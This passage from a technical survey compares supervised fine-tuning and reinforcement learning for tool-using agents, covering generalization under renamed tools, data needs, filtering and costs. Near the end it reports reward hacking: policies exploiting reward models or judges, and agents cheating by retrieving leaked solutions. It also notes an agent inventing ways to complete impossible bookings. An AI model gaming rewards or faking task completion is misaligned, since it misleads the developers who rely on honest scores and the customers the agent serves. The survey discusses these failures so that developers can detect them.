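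There was also less need for SFT as a first stage. The untrained models already wrote between 66 and 78 percent of the xLAM calls correctly, so they didn't need SFT to reach a first success, and GRPO's partial credit let them learn even from wrong answers. The models also had little to discover in the second stage, because the target for each example was a recorded response and they never saw what their calls would do.

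In practice, SFT and reinforcement learning often don't compete for data, because reinforcement learning can use tasks that nobody has demonstrated. A developer with demonstrations for 2,000 tasks and an automatic check for 20,000 may use all the demonstrations for SFT and still run reinforcement learning on all 20,000 tasks. The tool-calling study is more relevant to a team with a fixed set of labeled calls and no environment to run them in. For that team, SFT with LoRA on all the data was usually better than dividing the data between the two stages. Laskar and colleagues didn't test SFT on the full dataset followed by GRPO on the same examples, which would have shown whether GRPO adds anything when it doesn't take data from SFT.

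## Does the training carry over to new tools and environments?

If the airline's software team renames the fee-lookup function, or the airline buys a competitor with a different booking system, an agent that has only learned to reproduce the old commands will fail. One that has learned what each tool does should adapt. In the tool-calling study, GRPO had a small lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on unfamiliar datasets. Many researchers expect a larger lead because of a 2025 slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes."

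### Where the claim comes from

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it with changed rules. In the first task, a card game, the model combines the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows walking directions through real streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

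The researchers started from a model that had already been through some SFT. They gave one copy more SFT and trained another with PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. They also tested changes in appearance, such as red cards after training on black ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, except for the new directions, where it gives the percentage of correct steps.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
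|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Directions, streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

SFT made the model worse in every row of the table, and reinforcement learning made it better. But in the card game with new values, reinforcement learning added only about 3 points. Reinforcement learning also depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model revise it. Training improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten checks per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one.

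Chu and colleagues still found SFT necessary. When they applied reinforcement learning to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses, and the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. A little SFT fixed the format. But if a model had so much SFT that it became stuck on the training rule, reinforcement learning couldn't correct it.

### Solving the puzzle but ignoring the instructions

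In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) offer a fairly simple explanation for the collapse in navigation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up," "down," "left" and "right." When a new prompt told the model to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, its success rate fell from 98 percent to zero.

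The researchers then built a version of the test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The model succeeded 93 percent of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training.

To fix this, they replaced the four names with random words in each training example and explained the words in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included reasoning before each move. The table gives success rates in percent. The hard puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

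| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Arbitrary symbols | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on moves, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Varying the names almost eliminated the problem with renamed moves, but it didn't help with hard puzzles, where reasoning made more difference.

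The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. Lin and colleagues rewarded a move for matching the one chosen by a search program, so the model got almost no credit for a different move that worked equally well. A Llama model trained this way solved only 43 percent of ordinary puzzles. The reasoning demonstrations used for SFT also came from a model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning, so SFT could pass on that model's skill only after someone had run reinforcement learning to produce it.

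Varied prompts didn't fix the poor transfer in the card game from the original study either. Unlike a renamed move, which only requires the model to use a new label, a new card value requires different arithmetic. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, the Qwen model solved 6 percent of hands after SFT on answers alone and 7 percent after SFT on answers with varied card values. It solved 86 percent after SFT with reasoning and 80 percent after reinforcement learning.

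### Which examples each method learns from

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task if the attempts in a group all succeed or all fail, whereas SFT trains on every example. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this difference explains much of reinforcement learning's better transfer. They had a 7-billion-parameter model try eight times to name the object in each training photo, and called a photo easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise.

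SFT on the hard photos raised accuracy on similar photos from 78.3 to 85.3 percent but cut accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects from 57.3 to 43.3 percent. SFT on the same number of photos of medium difficulty raised both, to 85.5 and 58.7 percent.

The researchers then compared methods on the full training data, which also included a task of locating objects in pictures. Across four unfamiliar tests, ordinary SFT averaged 57.6 percent, GRPO 59.5 percent, and SFT without the hard examples 61.1 percent. (The paper prints 62.1 for the last figure, but the four scores it lists average 61.1.) Hard examples made up only 13.5 percent of the photos, but even a few can have a large effect because they produce larger updates.

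Deleting the hard examples would be risky for many agents. If a model solves almost no ScienceWorld tasks before training, nearly every demonstration is hard for it, and deleting those would remove what the developer wants to teach. The method is better suited to a model that can already solve most of the tasks.

Comparisons can also be unfair when one method trains on more examples than the other. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem. SFT on the usual dataset, which had one correct solution per problem, transferred worse. It transferred nearly as well when the dataset had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had seen, about 39,000, and equally well when the researchers added about 98,000 incorrect attempts.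 The larger datasets contained more of the unusual solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new problems.

Training on the best SFT dataset beat reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement-learning model had generated 90 percent of that dataset. Part of the original gap also seems to come from answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7 percent, while a model fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1 percent. Guessing would score about 10 percent, so the fine-tuned model probably gave many answers in a format the grading program couldn't parse.

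*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) lists other weaknesses in this literature, including SFT data without long reasoning, responses of uneven quality, and small or outdated models. Another is that many studies measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it can apply new ones elsewhere.

### Renaming an agent's tools

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents. Its test, PIPE, renames the actions in an environment without changing the tasks or what the actions do. One version uses synonyms, such as "press" for "click," and another uses meaningless symbols. Each action keeps its full description, so the prompt still contains everything an agent needs.

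PIPE was applied to 16 environments. The agents included the AgentLM models, which Zeng and colleagues had trained on the filtered trajectories from *AgentTuning*. The table gives scores on WebShop. The GPT models were not specifically trained on the *AgentTuning* trajectories.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
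| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |

AgentLM-14B scored highest with the original names but was almost useless when they were changed. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this training, also collapsed when the names were replaced with symbols, so synonyms are the fairer test. With synonyms, GPT-5-mini's score fell by 2 points and AgentLM-14B's fell by nearly 57.

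Some agents didn't respond to correction. In one WebShop transcript, an agent kept writing "click" although the environment allowed only "find" and "press." In ALFWorld, where the "go to" command had been renamed "navigate to," another agent kept writing "go to" despite repeated error messages.

WebShop was the worst case for AgentLM. The 7-billion-parameter version actually did slightly better on a database task when the names changed. Newer models also held up better. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on trajectories from AgentGym, a collection of environments, and compared each with its untrained version. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

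| Environment | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Before SFT | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| WebShop | After SFT | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| ScienceWorld | Before SFT | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| ScienceWorld | After SFT | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| ALFWorld | Before SFT | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld | After SFT | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

On WebShop, the model kept more than 90 percent of its gain. On ScienceWorld, it kept about half when names were replaced with synonyms and about a sixth when they were replaced with symbols. On ALFWorld, SFT improved the score with the original names but lowered it with new ones, so the ordinary benchmark would have been misleading about the training's effect.

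Gu and colleagues also measured how strongly an agent prefers familiar names when both old and new ones work. If an agent uses the old names $n_{\text{old}}$ times and the new ones $n_{\text{new}}$ times on a task, the ratio for that task is

$$\frac{n_{\text{old}}+1}{n_{\text{new}}+1}$$

and their score is the geometric mean of this ratio over all tasks. A score of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the untrained Qwen3-14B scored 1.23 and AgentLM-70B scored 9.91. But on WebShop, where AgentLM-70B failed so badly, it scored 0.93. A simple preference for old names therefore can't explain every failure.

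### Were reward-trained agents given the same test?

Gu and colleagues did not test any agent trained by reinforcement learning in these environments. PIPE therefore shows that SFT can make an agent dependent on particular names, but not that reinforcement learning would avoid this. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) points out that, as long as the names stay the same, an agent that recognizes a tool by its name makes the same calls as one that reads the description. Both earn the same reward, which is a good reason to think reinforcement learning might not prevent the dependence.

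Similar tests suggest that reward-trained agents have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and GRPO, using comparable amounts of compute. The tasks involved looking up places and doing simple calculations. To test the models, the researchers replaced tool names with synonyms or random names. In one case, they kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool.

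Both agents got worse. The SFT agent relied more on familiar names, while the GRPO agent was better at working from descriptions. But the GRPO agent was poor at recognizing tasks that its tools could not solve, which Lv and colleagues attribute to a reward focused on reaching an answer. An airline may be worse off with an agent that invents a way to complete an impossible booking than with one that stops at an unfamiliar command.

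*AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports a much larger gap. When tool definitions changed, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained by reinforcement learning saw its score fall from 0.678 to 0.482, while a 3-billion-parameter SFT agent's score fell from 0.598 to 0.025. The two agents differ in model as well as training method. The SFT agent's score also fell to 0.020 when the tools returned server errors, so it seems to have been fragile in general.

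Tajdini and colleagues found that unfamiliar changes to tools reduced the accuracy of a post-trained function-calling agent by nearly 25 percent. Their function-calling experiments used GRPO, a reward-based method, so training with a reward doesn't remove the dependence on familiar tools.

### Reinforcement learning in five environments

A new environment is a harder test than a renamed tool. Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train each Qwen2.5 model in one of five environments, then tested it in the other four. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). This table shows the change in score, in points, for the 7-billion-parameter model.

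| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| WebShop | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| TextCraft | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| BabyAI | +21.79 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | +14.93 | +5.91 |

Learning carried over very well within an environment. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The average gain in other environments was only 3.44 points, so reinforcement learning does not guarantee a general agent. Xi and colleagues did not train an SFT version, so their results don't show which method transfers better.

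Skills transferred best when they were useful in both the training environment and the new one. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. Before training, the model tended to paste the shopper's entire request into the search bar, but on SearchQA it learned to search for key details. Performance on ALFWorld was harder to improve by training in other environments, perhaps because ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens," which doesn't help an agent correct itself.

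The average loss after training on BabyAI comes entirely from WebShop, where the score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. The other three scores rose by an average of 1.8 points. Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, which may have made the agent dependent on such a list. This is plausible, but the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. Training on BabyAI is therefore not always harmful, and the explanation needs to account for the smaller model's improvement.

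### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. They report that the model kept its earlier skills and did at least as well in the new environment as a model trained only there. For example, an agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, compared with 86.50 before the second stage. It scored 82.50 on TextCraft, compared with 80.88 for an agent trained only on TextCraft.

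The full results support the claim about old skills better than the claim about new ones. Scores in the earlier environment fell by an average of 2 points, with the largest drop, 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. In the later environment, the agent scored an average of 2.3 points lower than one trained only there, and matched or beat it in just five of the 20 pairs. An agent that learned ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59 on BabyAI, compared with 88.79 for one that learned only BabyAI.

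Training in two environments didn't reliably help in a third. A model trained on TextCraft and BabyAI scored 23.00 on WebShop, below the untrained model's 28.59. The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI before SearchQA gave a score of 24.06 on ALFWorld, 10 points higher than the reverse order but still slightly below the untrained model's score. Xi and colleagues attribute the 10-point difference to moving from an easier environment to a harder one.

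Agents trained in all five environments, one after another, performed similarly to agents trained on a random mixture, although the sequentially trained agents forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA over the longer sequence. A developer who knows which environments an agent will use can therefore train it in all of them, but there is much less reason to expect that agent to handle a new environment.

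### What the model forgets

Training on new tasks can also damage abilities the model already had. After SFT on the AgentGym trajectories, Qwen3-14B's scores on a maze task and the word game Wordle both fell from 100 to 32, even with the original action names. Lin and colleagues describe work by Idan Shenfeld and others that found more forgetting after SFT than after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, which tends to keep the model closer to its starting point, whereas SFT may force it toward someone else's way of writing.

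The amount of SFT matters too. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed two models through SFT on the card game and then PPO. Accuracy on the training rule kept rising during SFT, but accuracy on the new rule peaked early and then fell:

| Model | Peak during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
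| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

Reinforcement learning recovered three quarters of the Llama model's losses and nearly all of the Qwen model's, but neither model exceeded its earlier peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that SFT has damaged. This may be true of the card game, but the model in AppWorld learned useful behavior through reinforcement learning without prior SFT. Jin and colleagues also agree with Chu and colleagues that reinforcement learning cannot undo extreme overtraining.

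The best point to stop SFT varies, so stopping early does not always help. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentTuning data, its database score with renamed actions fell at first and then recovered, so stopping early would have produced a more fragile agent. A safer way to choose between saved versions of the model is to test them in a copy of the test environment with different tool names.

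Whether SFT helps later reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which SFT mainly helped weak models and could harm strong ones. It also describes a later study that traced some reported advantages of more complicated methods to software bugs. Once the researchers fixed the bugs, ordinary SFT followed by reinforcement learning performed best.

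### Making supervised fine-tuning transfer better

The easiest remedy is to vary the tool names in the training data. An airline could make several copies of each recorded conversation and rename the tools in each copy, keeping the names consistent across the tool list, the calls and any error messages. This would require no new demonstrations or live booking system. Lv and colleagues propose a broader version that also adds tool failures to the training trajectories. The trajectories must then show sensible responses to those failures, or the agent will learn to ignore them.

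Even varied names may not be enough, because each copy contributes its own loss and nothing requires the model to treat equivalent tools alike. It could learn to handle the kinds of change in the training data and fail on others. Tajdini and colleagues therefore compare the model's choices directly. They replace tool and argument names with neutral ones, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, and make a second version with different names. If $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in the first version and $q(a)$ the probability of choosing the equivalent action in the second, the penalty for one decision is

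$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the model chooses between looking up the fee, rebooking and replying to the customer. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in the first version and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 in the second, the penalty is about 0.23. Training adds this penalty, averaged over all the decisions in a response, to the ordinary loss.

A fuller version for reinforcement learning also adds worse copies of tools, such as a deprecated forecast, and compares the agent's average choices with and without them. When the agent is in use, a small program translates between the neutral names and the real ones. The method recovered 10.5 percent of accuracy on unfamiliar interfaces without reducing accuracy on the original one. Tajdini and colleagues report that it also made an SFT agent on WebShop robust to renamed actions.

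Mixing data sources can also help. In the mathematics experiments, with one solution per problem, the best dataset took 70 percent of its solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 30 percent from a larger model. Solutions close to what the student would write worked better than the larger model's alone, and including some of the larger model's added variety. The mixed training in the tool-calling study also avoided the worst failures on unfamiliar data. A developer with trajectories from one environment would probably gain more from adding ordinary conversations and other tools than from adding thousands more trajectories of the same kind.

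Developers can also limit how much SFT changes the model. Lin and colleagues tried penalizing departures from the model's original weights or probabilities. The penalties helped when the names of the moves changed, but less than varied prompts did, and they could slightly lower performance on familiar puzzles.

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, seems to have a larger effect. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.6 percent on artistic images after SFT with LoRA and 28.4 percent after full SFT, which adjusts all the weights. The gap was smaller with GRPO, where the model scored 51.4 percent with LoRA and 46.7 percent without it. The experiments were designed to test a data filter, so this is only a rough comparison. But if the pattern holds for agents, studies that compare reinforcement learning only with full SFT will exaggerate the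 advantage of reinforcement learning on new tasks.

Some of the damage may be reversible without more training. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly rotated the directions and barely changed the amounts. Restoring the original directions for the 20 percent with the most stretching brought back 70 to 80 percent of performance under the new card rule. This method would need testing on a booking agent before anyone relied on it, since restoring the directions may also undo some of what the agent learned about bookings.

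## How much data, computing and engineering each method needs

A developer may be unable to supply what the most effective training method needs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs demonstrations, preference training needs pairs of attempts, and reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can check. Estimates of the amount needed vary most for demonstrations. Some developers report success with fewer than a hundred, while others train on hundreds of billions of tokens.

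### Seventy-eight demonstrations

In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for a small dataset. They collected 60 requests from software developers and researchers and used GPT-5 to write 18 more from code changes on GitHub. Four doctoral students then worked through each request with GPT-5 in a command-line program, retrying until they succeeded. The 78 resulting trajectories average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total.

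The researchers trained GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on these trajectories and, separately, on three existing datasets. They tested each version on AgencyBench, a set of software and research projects in which the agent has up to three rounds to meet the requirements.

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| Coding-agent dataset | 10,000 | 47.8% |
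| Web-agent dataset | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2% |

LIMI's lead over the 10,000 examples is 25.7 percentage points. The paper at one point gives it as "53.7 percentage points," but 53.7 percent is the relative gain.

The difference is still large, but AgencyBench has only ten tasks. The training requests covered the same two kinds of work as the test, and the students recorded them in the same command-line program. The paper's example request is a project to build the board game Gomoku in five stages, and one of the ten test tasks is also a Gomoku game. If that example comes from the training set, the model practiced part of the test.

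The comparison datasets are also weak baselines, since training on two of the three made GLM-4.5 worse. The results show that unsuitable data can do harm, but not that 78 good trajectories are as useful as 7,800 good ones. Testing that would require training on different amounts of the same kind of data.

LIMI made much less difference on benchmarks other than AgencyBench. Without the command-line tools, the average of seven scores for coding, science and customer service rose only from 48.7 to 50.0 percent. With the tools, it rose from 42.1 to 45.6 percent. Xiao and colleagues report a larger rise with the tools, from 43.0 to 57.2 percent, but their averages include the AgencyBench results.

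### Drawing out an ability and installing one

The open model *IQuest-Q1* was trained on more than 290 billion tokens during SFT, nearly 90,000 times as many as LIMI. Its developers had already run an agent on more than a million tasks to collect trajectories for an earlier phase of training.

These results are compatible because the two teams had different starting points. GLM-4.5 was already an agent, with a reported success rate of about 91 percent on tool calls, so Xiao and colleagues needed to change how it used its existing abilities. The *IQuest-Q1* team was building an agent for coding, office work, web search and cybersecurity, and wanted it to work with several sets of tools.

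Suppose an airline's model can look up a change fee and compare it with the customer's limit, but does so in only 30 percent of conversations. A few dozen demonstrations may be enough to make this its usual behavior, because it can already do each step. If the airline instead wants the model to memorize 400 internal fare codes, 78 conversations probably won't mention them all. A developer can get a rough idea of which situation applies by running the model on the task 100 times with clear instructions before fine-tuning it. If it sometimes succeeds, a small dataset is worth trying first.

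In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) measured how performance changes with the number of demonstrations. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on trajectories from a larger open model, GLM-4.5-Air, and tested it on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. The costs include generating the data and training on it.

| Trajectories | Issues resolved | Cost |
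|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | – |
| 400 | 33.5% | $75 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | $280 |
| 3,000 | 39.7% | $560 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | $1,382 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | $2,987 |

The first 400 trajectories added 9 points. The next 15,600 added 13, or about 2.5 points per doubling of the dataset. We would expect this pattern if a small dataset draws out abilities the model already has and further learning is slower, although other explanations could produce the same curve.

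The model also needed fewer trajectories when the data was relevant. After training on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a web framework, it resolved 52.2 percent of the Django issues, about the same as its teacher's 51.2 percent. It could not match the teacher even after training on 16,000 trajectories of general coding data.

### Which trajectories are worth keeping

Most teams filter coding trajectories by whether the final code passed its tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because the student model also learns any pointless steps that came before the fix.

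The CodeArts Model Team tested a stricter filter in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026). A simple statistical model first scores each trajectory on features such as how often its tool calls worked and how many tokens it used. A language model then rates each segment of the promising trajectories from 1 to 10, and training uses only the highly rated segments. The team used 752 trajectories for the Python tests. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved.

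| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful attempts | Trained with the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.6% | 34.4% | 43.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 42.2% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (230B) | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.7 (355B) | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.4% |

The smallest model gained the most, partly because it learned to write commands that ran and to submit its work. Training on successful attempts made the two largest models slightly worse, and the stricter filter raised their scores by only about 2 points. The team suggests that these models are close to the limit of the benchmark.

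Strong models can still improve a lot where they repeatedly make a specific mistake. GLM-4.7 often failed at ArkTS, a language for Huawei's HarmonyOS, because it used a feature that the similar language TypeScript allows but ArkTS forbids. After it was trained on 924 trajectories, the share of its apps that compiled rose from 42.8 to 61.3 percent.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) also found an advantage in selecting training data by behavior rather than outcome. Its agent, which trains other language models, scored 30.66 overall with the behavior filter and 26.13 with the outcome filter. It completed at least one training run in all 12 test settings with the behavior filter and in ten with the outcome filter. However, the outcome filter led to improvements in eight settings and the behavior filter in seven.

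Checking the final result may matter little. To make data without running tests, Shen and colleagues had the teacher model change some code, describe the change, and then try to reproduce it from the description alone. Models trained on attempts that reproduced none of the original lines did about as well as models trained on attempts that reproduced all of them. In *AgentTuning*, by contrast, keeping only successful trajectories helped a great deal. One possible reason for the difference is that a strong modern teacher still searches and edits sensibly when it gets the final answer wrong.

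Developers can filter training trajectories without a language model. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) scores coding trajectories with seven measures of their structure and reports that selecting by these scores produces better agents.

However, when there is very little data, filtering it helps much less than adding more. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on between 500 and 2,000 coding trajectories. The model was too weak to resolve many issues, so Han measured its loss on trajectories outside the training set. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 trajectories cut the loss by about 13 percent. Choosing the 500 best-scoring trajectories instead of a random 500 cut it by only 0.7 percent.

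With 2,000 training trajectories, Han's filter reduced the loss by 3.6 percent, but only on test trajectories that scored highly on the same filter. On randomly chosen test trajectories, the filtered and random training sets gave almost identical losses (0.3943 and 0.3939). The filter therefore made the model better at predicting the kind of trajectory the filter selects, which may or may not make it a better agent.

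### What a developer must supply

The table compares typical versions of each method.

| | SFT | DPO | RLHF with PPO | GRPO on environment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Preference pairs and tasks to attempt | Tasks with a checker |
| Outside help | People or a stronger model to demonstrate | A judge or checker | Human judges | None, if the model sometimes succeeds |
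| Live environment during training | No | No | Yes, for agents | Yes |
| Models in memory | 1 | 2: policy and reference | 4: policy, reference, reward model and baseline predictor | 1, or 2 with a reference model |
| Attempts generated per round | None | None | Usually hundreds | 512 and 2,048 in two recent studies |
| Main settings to tune | Learning rate, number of passes, data mixture | Also $\beta$ and the weight of any SFT term | Also reward model, clipping, and penalty for drift | Also group size, clipping, reward design and step limit |

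GRPO is popular in large part because it needs less memory than PPO. NVIDIA's *Training Approaches*, a guide for developers, says that PPO takes a lot of computing resources to run because of its additional models. GRPO with an automatic checker doesn't need two of these, the reward model and the baseline predictor.

GRPO still requires generating many attempts. In the tool-calling study, Laskar and colleagues used 256 requests per round and eight responses to each, or 2,048 responses. Each attempt was a single response, whereas a coding agent's attempt takes many steps. *SWE-MeM* (2026), which trains coding agents to manage their own memory, used 64 tasks per round with eight attempts at each. It limited attempts to 150 steps to reduce computing, but a round could still require up to 76,800 calls to the model. Its SFT stage made three passes over 8,728 examples.

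A developer must divide any budget for human work between demonstrations and comparisons. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, found that SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, combining SFT with preference training worked better, and the best share for preference data often grew with the budget. They did not test agents, whose long trajectories are hard to compare, so demonstrations may deserve a larger share for agents than these results suggest.

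### What training costs

Researchers usually report computing in GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processor running for an hour. The H100 and A100 are NVIDIA graphics processors, and renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, according to Shen and colleagues.

Reinforcement learning took much more GPU time than SFT in two projects that report the stages separately. *CODESKILL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to maintain a library of skills for coding agents, using about 80 H100-hours for SFT and about 840 for reinforcement learning. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trained a research agent, reports 3 GPU-hours of SFT and 750 of reinforcement learning on A100s.

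Most of the extra computing goes into generating attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of mathematical and coding problems, used 64 of its 80 processors for this. Its runs ranged from about 3,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used 256 H100s for about 16 hours, or roughly 4,100 GPU-hours. Its six runs with different settings took nearly 25,000 GPU-hours in total.

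Better rewards can make training shorter and cheaper. *DEEPRUBRIC* graded research reports with more detailed criteria and needed 140 training steps at a total cost of about $1,700, compared with 1,900 steps and more than $30,000 for an earlier system.

A less obvious cost of SFT is running the teacher. Shen and colleagues spent about 19 cents on each trajectory, 13 to generate it and 6 to train on it. Even so, they estimate that SFT could match SkyRL-Agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, for $352 instead of $9,202. They don't count the cost of developing the teacher, which is reasonable if a suitable open model already exists.

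SFT can also require a lot of computing at large scale. One *IQuest-Q1* training run on 2.35 billion tokens took 938.7 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 290 billion tokens would take about 116,000 GPU-hours.

A developer using a commercial service may care more about whether the bill is predictable. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, supervised and preference training cost a set amount per token in the dataset, so the developer can calculate the bill in advance. The guide lists reinforcement training of o4-mini at $100 per hour, which makes the bill harder to predict because it depends on how long the run takes.

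### Building something to practice in

For many companies, building the environment will cost more than the computing. AppWorld, a simulation of consumer apps, took 14 months to build and has about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 tests.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. They report that a copy of a website costs around $20,000, while a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task with its checker usually costs between $200 and $2,000. One interviewee said many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Another said SFT is more practical when good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable checker is not.

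Language models can stand in for some of this software. Chuang and colleagues used one to judge outcomes in their PayPal experiments and report more than 90 percent agreement with human experts. But when assessing whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal in 50 conversations, the judge and both experts all agreed only 82.7 percent of the time. A developer could tolerate that error rate when filtering demonstrations, but it is more dangerous in a reward because the agent can learn to exploit it.

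### How training goes wrong

An SFT run rarely collapses, but its loss can fall normally while the model develops a serious fault. In a sample of 100 attempts by the *RSI-Dojo* agent to train other models, 23 produced a model that didn't stop properly because of an error with the marker that ends a response. A developer would notice this the first time the model ran. General damage is harder to spot unless the developer also tests the original model under the same conditions. On two of the three datasets in the tool-calling study, SFT on all the weights made the 4-billion-parameter model perform worse than it had before training, but SFT with LoRA did not.

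DPO training can fail without the usual measures showing it, as happened with Tang's customer-service agent, so the developer also has to track the probability the model assigns to the preferred actions.

If a policy trained with RLHF learns to exploit the reward model, its score from that model keeps rising, and the developer has to collect new human judgments to detect the problem. PPO's collapse on ALFWorld, by contrast, was obvious because the success rate dropped.

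GRPO often stalls because all the attempts at a task earn the same reward. A developer can detect this by counting such tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they would train on it.

Cheating, such as retrieving a leaked solution, is much harder to detect because the reward goes up. The developer has to audit the transcripts.

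Reinforcement learning also has technical problems that SFT avoids. One program usually generates the attempts and another trains the model, and the two may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In models that send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, the two programs may also choose different subnetworks, so *SWE-MeM* records the original choices and reuses them in training. If a booking system the agent uses crashes and every attempt fails, training may discourage sensible commands, so *IQuest-Q1* excludes failures that the agent didn't cause.

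### When a checker becomes cheaper than more demonstrations

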